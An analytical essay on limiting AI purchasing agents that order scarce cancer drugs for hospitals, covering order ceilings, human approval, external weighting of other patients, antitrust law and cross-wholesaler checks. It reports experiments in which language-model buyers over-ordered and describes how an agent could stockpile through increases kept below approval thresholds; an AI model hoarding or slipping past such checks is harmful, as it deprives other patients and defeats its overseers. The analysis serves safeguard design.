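A hospital that installs a purchasing agent has to set the agent's limits now, although nobody has tested how such agents behave when they compete for the same scarce medicine. People who agree that hoarding is harmful can still disagree about who should prevent it. One view is that the agent should get its hospital whatever it legally can and leave fairness to suppliers and regulators. Another is that the agent should take account of patients elsewhere. A third is that someone outside the hospital should limit the agent's orders, whatever its goal.

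### Whose job it is to prevent hoarding

The case for an agent that simply serves its hospital rests on knowledge and accountability. On the morning of the inspection notice, the agent has data on its own hospital's stock but very little on anyone else's. The wholesaler is better placed to divide the supply because it can see the depot and the orders of all ten hospitals. A regulator can answer publicly for its choices, whereas nobody appointed the agent to weigh the needs of patients in different towns. A hospital that doubts its agent puts it first may also switch to a vendor that promises a more loyal one.

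This view has a timing problem. When the agent reads the notice, no supplier has imposed limits yet, and the US law against hoarding doesn't specify a quantity, so the agent can legally do the damage before anyone responsible for fairness has started work.

An agent that considers patients at other hospitals provides a safeguard at the time it places an order. It could also respond to situations that no rule-maker foresaw. A decent pharmacist thinks about patients across town, and it would be odd to replace that pharmacist with software designed to ignore them. But the agent has to estimate a harm it can't observe, and if rival hospitals are less scrupulous, they may stockpile the vials it leaves.

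A purchase limit set from outside the hospital works whether the agent is selfish, mistaken or badly instructed, and it can also cover human buyers. It protects a hospital that wants to show restraint, because its rivals face the same limit. However, someone has to set the limit, and one that suits most hospitals will be too low for a hospital whose number of patients has just doubled.

A hospital could combine these views by using an agent that serves the hospital loyally within a limit set by an outside body and never lies to a supplier. The views conflict only when the agent could legally order more than it judges to be fair.

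### The duty to a hospital's own patients

The obvious objection to any restraint is that a hospital's first duty is to its own patients. It has accepted responsibility for them, and a doctor would find it hard to tell a patient that the hospital had left her drug at the depot for other hospitals' patients.

This duty is real, but it is strongest for patients already in treatment and weakens as the order grows. The first extra vials would go to people with appointments this month, while the last of the 600 would go to people who need the drug ten weeks from now, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed with cancer. A patient at another hospital may need one of those last vials within days.

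A shared limit can also be better for a hospital's own patients if the hospital doesn't know whether it would win a rush. The ten hospitals in the running example hold 1,200 vials between them and the depot holds another 1,200, which is 24 days' supply if everyone orders as usual. In a rush, two hospitals get 600 vials each and can last 72 days, while the other eight have only the 12 days' supply on their shelves.

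Suppose the factory stays shut for two weeks on average and is equally likely to reopen on any day. If everyone orders as usual, each hospital has an 18% chance of running out. After a rush, the chance is under 1% for the two winners and 42% for the other eight. A hospital with an equal chance of being any of the ten therefore faces a 34% risk, nearly double the risk when everyone orders as usual.

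This argument won't persuade a large health system with the best software, because it knows it will probably be one of the winners. To hold back, it would need either some concern for patients elsewhere or a rule it can't avoid. The rule could still respect its duty to its own patients by letting it secure several weeks of treatment for them.

### What developers tell their models about third parties

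The companies that make language models publish rules on how their models should treat people other than their customers. The rules are general, so applying them to a hospital's order takes some interpretation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests should still carry weight. When the two conflict, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". This comparison is less helpful in a shortage, because no code specifies how many vials are too many for one hospital to buy.

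Another of their examples is a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. By analogy, an agent could order for its hospital alone but could not tell the wholesaler that 40 patients were waiting when there were 10. It arguably could not order 600 vials when it needed 150 either, because Askell and colleagues count creating a false impression through actions as deception. (A wholesaler that expects padded orders may not be deceived.)

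When no one is deceived, Claude has to weigh harms against benefits, considering factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how much difference Claude's action makes. The 600-vial order looks bad on severity, breadth and consent. But the harm is uncertain, and the last factor leaves a loophole. If other hospitals are going to empty the depot anyway, one more order changes little for the patients who go without, and every agent buying from the depot could reason this way.

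The wording of the hospital's instructions matters too, because Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own than for what it is told to do. Claude would have more latitude to order 600 vials if a pharmacist asked for exactly that than if it chose the number itself after being told to keep the hospital supplied. They also write that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, which is true of an agent that orders too little medicine.

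Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but Askell and colleagues accept that rules make sense when errors have severe consequences or when individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Errors in a shortage can kill patients, and the experiments with language-model buyers give little reason to trust their judgment about quantities. A fixed ceiling on orders therefore seems justified by Anthropic's reasoning.

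In an earlier version of the Model Spec, its published rules for the GPT models, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey developers and users unless a higher rule applied. The highest rules mostly prohibited contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm and breaking the law. A large, legal order for a cancer drug probably breaks none of these, since any harm to other patients is indirect. If two of the highest rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing by default, which is unsafe when a purchasing agent's hospital is running out of a drug.

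OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the revised rules, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, attend to the circumstances of those affected, and follow relevant professional norms. The professional norm for a purchasing agent is ambiguous because the pharmacists' guidelines advise against hoarding, yet most pharmacy managers in the 2018 survey reported it.

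OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model given vague instructions may have to fill in details itself, and should carefully control real-world side effects when it does. "Never run out of carboplatin" is a vague instruction, and a shortage at a neighboring hospital would be a side effect.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how many vials to order after an ambiguous notice is a difficult case, and neither company's general principles give a number.

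Published intentions are also weak evidence of what a model will do. In the typhoon game that Joo and colleagues ran, both Claude models over-ordered by more than the two GPT models, even though their instructions covered every company's costs.

### A ceiling on orders

The simplest constraint is a maximum order. Let $d$ be the hospital's weekly use before the alert, $T$ the number of weeks of supply it may have, $S$ its stock on hand and $O$ all its outstanding orders. The agent may then order at most

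$$\max(0,\; T d - S - O).$$

A hospital smaller than the one in the running example used 40 vials a week before the alert and is allowed six weeks' supply, or 240 vials. It holds 100 vials and is waiting for 60, so its ceiling for a new order is 240 − 100 − 60 = 80 vials.

If the rule ignored outstanding orders, the ceiling would be 140, and the agent could order 140 vials every day until the first delivery arrived. Measuring $d$ by what patients used before the alert, not by recent purchases, stops panic buying from raising the ceiling. Without the zero, a hospital with 300 vials and nothing on order would get a ceiling of −60, which software might misread as an instruction to return stock.

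The hard part is choosing $T$. For the hospital in the running example, which uses 70 vials a week and holds 120, a $T$ of six weeks gives an order ceiling of 300 vials. That is half of the 600-vial order, but if all ten hospitals ordered up to their ceilings, they would ask for 3,000 vials from a depot that holds 1,200. The depot could fill all ten orders only if $T$ were 24 days or less. To hold each hospital to its usual 70 vials, $T$ would have to be 19 days. A hospital can't work this out alone because it doesn't know what the depot holds, so a ceiling it sets for itself may well be too high.

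Joo and colleagues found a similar problem with simple ordering rules in the typhoon game, where a reserve that made sense for one buyer could be excessive when every buyer had one. A small reserve at the importer, the company directly behind the port, slightly lowered the whole chain's cost. When all four companies added reserves by the same rule, the warning no longer lowered the cost, even when each added only a quarter of the benchmark amount.

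The best experimental evidence for a ceiling comes from Long and colleagues, who found that a spending limit cut costs for all the models they tried. They say such limits prevent costly actions when an agent's reasoning fails, but don't make the agent better at the task. In their trials, two older models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. A ceiling therefore belongs in the ordering system, which can reject an excessive order, as well as in the agent's instructions. Because these agents had no rival buyers, the opioid allotments of 2020 are better evidence about competing hospitals. Opioid purchases stayed fairly steady that year while hospitals rushed to buy sedatives.

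### When patients move

Suppose a nearby clinic closes and sends its patients, who need 20 vials a week, to the smaller hospital. The hospital now uses 60 vials a week, but $d$ is still 40, so its stock and outstanding orders together still can't exceed 240. As long as deliveries are quick, this does little harm. Each vial used makes room for another order, and the hospital has four weeks' supply instead of six.

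Slow deliveries are a much bigger problem. If each order takes five weeks to arrive, 240 vials on order can supply at most 48 a week. That would have been enough for the original patients, who need 40, but the hospital is now at least 12 vials short every week. It needs an exception that raises $d$ to 60. With the original 100 vials in stock and 60 on order, its ceiling would be 200 instead of 80.

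The exception should depend on evidence that the agent can't invent, such as matching patient records from the clinic. It should also lower the clinic's $d$ from 20 to zero, so that the allowance moves with the patients and the total of all ceilings stays the same. If a decision would take days, the hospital could get the higher ceiling at once and lose it after a week unless someone confirmed the transfer.

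Other exceptions are harder because need rises in one place without falling in another. In 2023, patients who couldn't get cisplatin switched to carboplatin, so hospitals needed more carboplatin than they had used before. Someone then has to decide whether there is enough supply to raise the ceilings for all these hospitals.

### Human approval for unusual orders

A hospital could also require a person to approve unusual orders. That person needs time, a clear definition of "unusual" and enough information to judge each order. A good approver would catch many of the errors that language models made in simulations, such as overlooking an order already on its way.

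Hoarding is harder to stop by requiring approval because the approver works for the same hospital as the agent. A pharmacy director who shared Curtis Haas's view that slow buyers get nothing might approve an order for all 600 vials. An approver at a regional body would have less reason to favor the hospital, but would take longer to answer.

An agent can build up a stockpile through increases too small to trigger any approval threshold. If it needs approval only for orders more than 50% above normal, it can order 100 vials a week instead of 70, and after ten weeks it will have an extra month's supply. In the typhoon game, the agents' explanations for such increases sounded sensible. One retailer run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 wanted to order "slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". But when the second warning pointed toward the port, the four companies in the Sonnet chains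 ordered about 33 extra units in five days, more than eight days of customer demand. An approver should see the running total of extra stock as well as each order.

Approval also has to come early. The agents in that game placed most of their extra orders after the first warning, when the chance of a closure was only 50%, and couldn't cancel those orders. After false alarms, their supply chains carried 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the benchmark. A hospital could let its agent order the usual 70 vials immediately and hold the order for the other 530 until a person had reviewed it. The delay wouldn't harm patients if the notice proved to be a false alarm.

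### A cost for depriving other patients

A designer who wants the agent to consider other patients can build them into the newsvendor rule. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the hospital will need one more vial, and $r$ the chance that buying it leaves a patient elsewhere without treatment. Assume that a missing vial does the same harm anywhere, and let $w$ be the weight the agent gives to other hospitals' patients. The agent should buy the vial only if

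$$\pi > \frac{C_o + w\,r\,C_u}{C_u + C_o}.$$

With $w = 0$, this is the ordinary rule, and the threshold is 1% at the costs in the running example. If the agent values all patients equally ($w = 1$) and $r$ is 30%, the threshold is 31%. For a closure that lasts two weeks on average, this lowers the hospital's target stock from about 650 vials to about 165. If the agent gives other patients half as much weight, the target is about 260 vials. When supply is plentiful, $r$ is close to zero, so the hospital can still build a buffer stock.

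The target depends heavily on $r$, which the agent has to guess. If it guesses 2% instead of 30%, the target for equal weights rises from 165 vials to about 490. Training that rewards an agent for its own hospital's supply would favor low guesses. The purchasing agent in ShortageSim made a similar mistake when it judged its own large order to be harmless.

A low guess for $r$ may be correct. If rival hospitals are about to empty the depot, $r$ is small, and an agent following the formula will join the rush. Anthropic's list of factors has the same loophole. A designer could close it by having the agent calculate what would happen if every hospital used its rule. Ten orders of 600 vials would come to five times what the depot holds, so the agent would order less, but it would do so even when its rivals did not cut their orders.

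Someone also has to choose $w$. A hospital that takes its duty to its own patients seriously will want $w$ below 1, and one that never thinks about it will leave it at zero.

No experiment seems to have penalized an agent for depriving a rival's patients. The typhoon game suggests that a shared goal isn't enough to stop over-ordering. Long and colleagues found that more specific instructions helped some weaker models. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44% when they asked for the lowest weighted average of holding and backlog costs instead of the lowest total cost. More advanced models' results hardly changed, so precise instructions alone may not correct their mistakes.

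### Restraint that depends on other hospitals

A hospital that holds back alone may achieve very little. Suppose the wholesaler divides the depot's 1,200 vials in proportion to orders, and hospitals that hold back order their usual 70 vials while the others order 600.

| Restrained hospitals | Each restrained hospital receives | Each other hospital receives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | – |
| 9 | 68 | 585 |
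| 5 | 25 | 215 |
| 1 | 15 | 132 |
| 0 | – | 120 |

If nine hospitals each order 600 vials, the tenth gets 120 if it also orders 600 and 15 if it holds back. Holding back leaves its own patients with more than ten fewer days of treatment and gives each of the other hospitals about one extra day.

The hospital could instead tell its agent to order 70 vials as long as the other hospitals do the same. But in a rush, watching the others and retaliating comes too late. If nine hospitals hold back and another orders 600 vials, that one order empties the depot and leaves the nine with nothing to compete for.

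A better arrangement is to check the orders before the wholesaler fills them. Each morning, a neutral body could collect all ten orders and forward them if they were within the agreed limits. If any hospital exceeded its limit, all ten would be free to order what they liked. A hospital that broke the agreement would get 120 vials in the rush that followed, the same number it would have received over the next 12 days by complying. It would therefore gain nothing by cheating unless it expected to get more than the others in the rush.

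An agreement that requires all ten hospitals to comply fails if one does not. Lowering the requirement to nine lets one hospital hoard without penalty, and the table shows that one hoarder is enough to empty the depot.

Software could make such conditions more credible than the promise Haas offered his readers. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. But hospitals will use different agents, and a hospital could show its neighbors a restrained program while running another, so checking the actual orders is more reliable than checking the code.

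### Reporting stock to a neutral body

The right value of $T$ depends on how much of the drug everyone has. Hospitals could report their stock, use and outstanding orders every day to a neutral body, such as a state health department. That body would need common product codes and some power to act on the figures. Such reporting is feasible, since US hospitals told the federal government how many days' supply of masks and gowns they had during the pandemic.

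Publishing the figures could start a rush, so the neutral body could keep them private and publish only $T$.

Hospitals would also have a reason to under-report their stock if they expected officials to ask them to share it. A hospital with 720 vials might report only 120. An auditor could detect this by comparing the number of vials the hospital bought with the number its patients used plus the stock it reported, which would leave 600 vials unaccounted for.

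### How antitrust law limits cooperation

Competing hospitals that agree on how much to buy may break antitrust law, even if they mean well. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it covers buyers as well as sellers. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied it to sugar refiners accused of agreeing on what they would pay beet growers. Buyers who jointly cut their purchases can push prices down, and producers may then produce less, which would be especially harmful for low-priced injectables. A court might well accept a temporary ceiling that leaves patients' total use unchanged, because its purpose is different, but hospitals may not want to be the first to defend one in court.

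Hospitals already buy jointly through group purchasing organisations, usually without legal trouble. Sharing data is riskier when the data are recent and detailed. A 1996 federal policy protected health care providers that exchanged price and cost data if a third party collected them, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined at least five providers. Figures that old would be useless in the running example, where the depot holds 12 days' supply. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew even that protection in 2023.

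Purchasing agents could create an agreement that nobody at the hospitals intended. Hospitals that independently change their orders after reading the same notice have not agreed to anything. But if one agent offers to stay at 70 vials if a second agent does too, and the second accepts, a prosecutor could argue that the hospitals have an agreement even if no employee read the messages.

A vendor that pooled its customers' private stock data and chose orders for all of them would also be taking a legal risk. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data that its software used to recommend rents. Even if the vendor were trying to spread medicine fairly, it would be using competitors' data in a similar way.

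Government involvement makes cooperation legally safer. In April 2020 the Justice Department told five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that it would not challenge their joint work with federal agencies to supply protective equipment. The Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defense when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. States can also provide immunity, but only if state policy clearly authorizes the arrangement and officials actively supervise it. Minnesota's non-binding recommendations may not meet that test.

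The safest design is probably for each hospital to report separately to a public body that sets the ceilings, so that hospitals don't need to see each other's figures or make promises to each other. A hospital that adopts a ceiling on its own also has no agreement to defend, but it may be the one that gets 15 vials.

### Checks across wholesalers

A purchase limit in a hospital's own software works only while the hospital leaves it switched on. A wholesaler can also enforce a limit, but it sees only its own sales. A hospital with a limit of 80 vials could order 80 from each of three wholesalers, and each order would appear to be within the limit. Enforcing the limit therefore requires someone to add up the hospital's orders across all wholesalers.

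The US government already does something like this for opioids. A 2018 law requires the Drug Enforcement Administration to let distributors see how many others supply a given pharmacy or practitioner, and the total quantity of opioids they deliver. A similar system for other scarce medicines would not require wholesalers, who are also competitors, to show each other their individual sales. But it would have to update almost instantly, because a monthly report would arrive long after the depot was empty.

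Adding up orders across wholesalers could penalise a hospital that is honestly trying several sources. If each wholesaler ships a quarter of what customers order, a hospital that needs 80 vials and may order only 80 in total will receive 20. The check should therefore stop counting the unfilled part of an order once the hospital cancels it. The agent could then order 80 vials, receive 20, cancel the other 60 and order those from the next wholesaler. Working through wholesalers this way might take a pharmacist all afternoon, but an agent could do it in minutes without exceeding the ceiling.

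Gray-market purchases would still go uncounted. To prevent them, the hospital could give its agent a list of approved sellers and have the payment system reject payments to anyone else.
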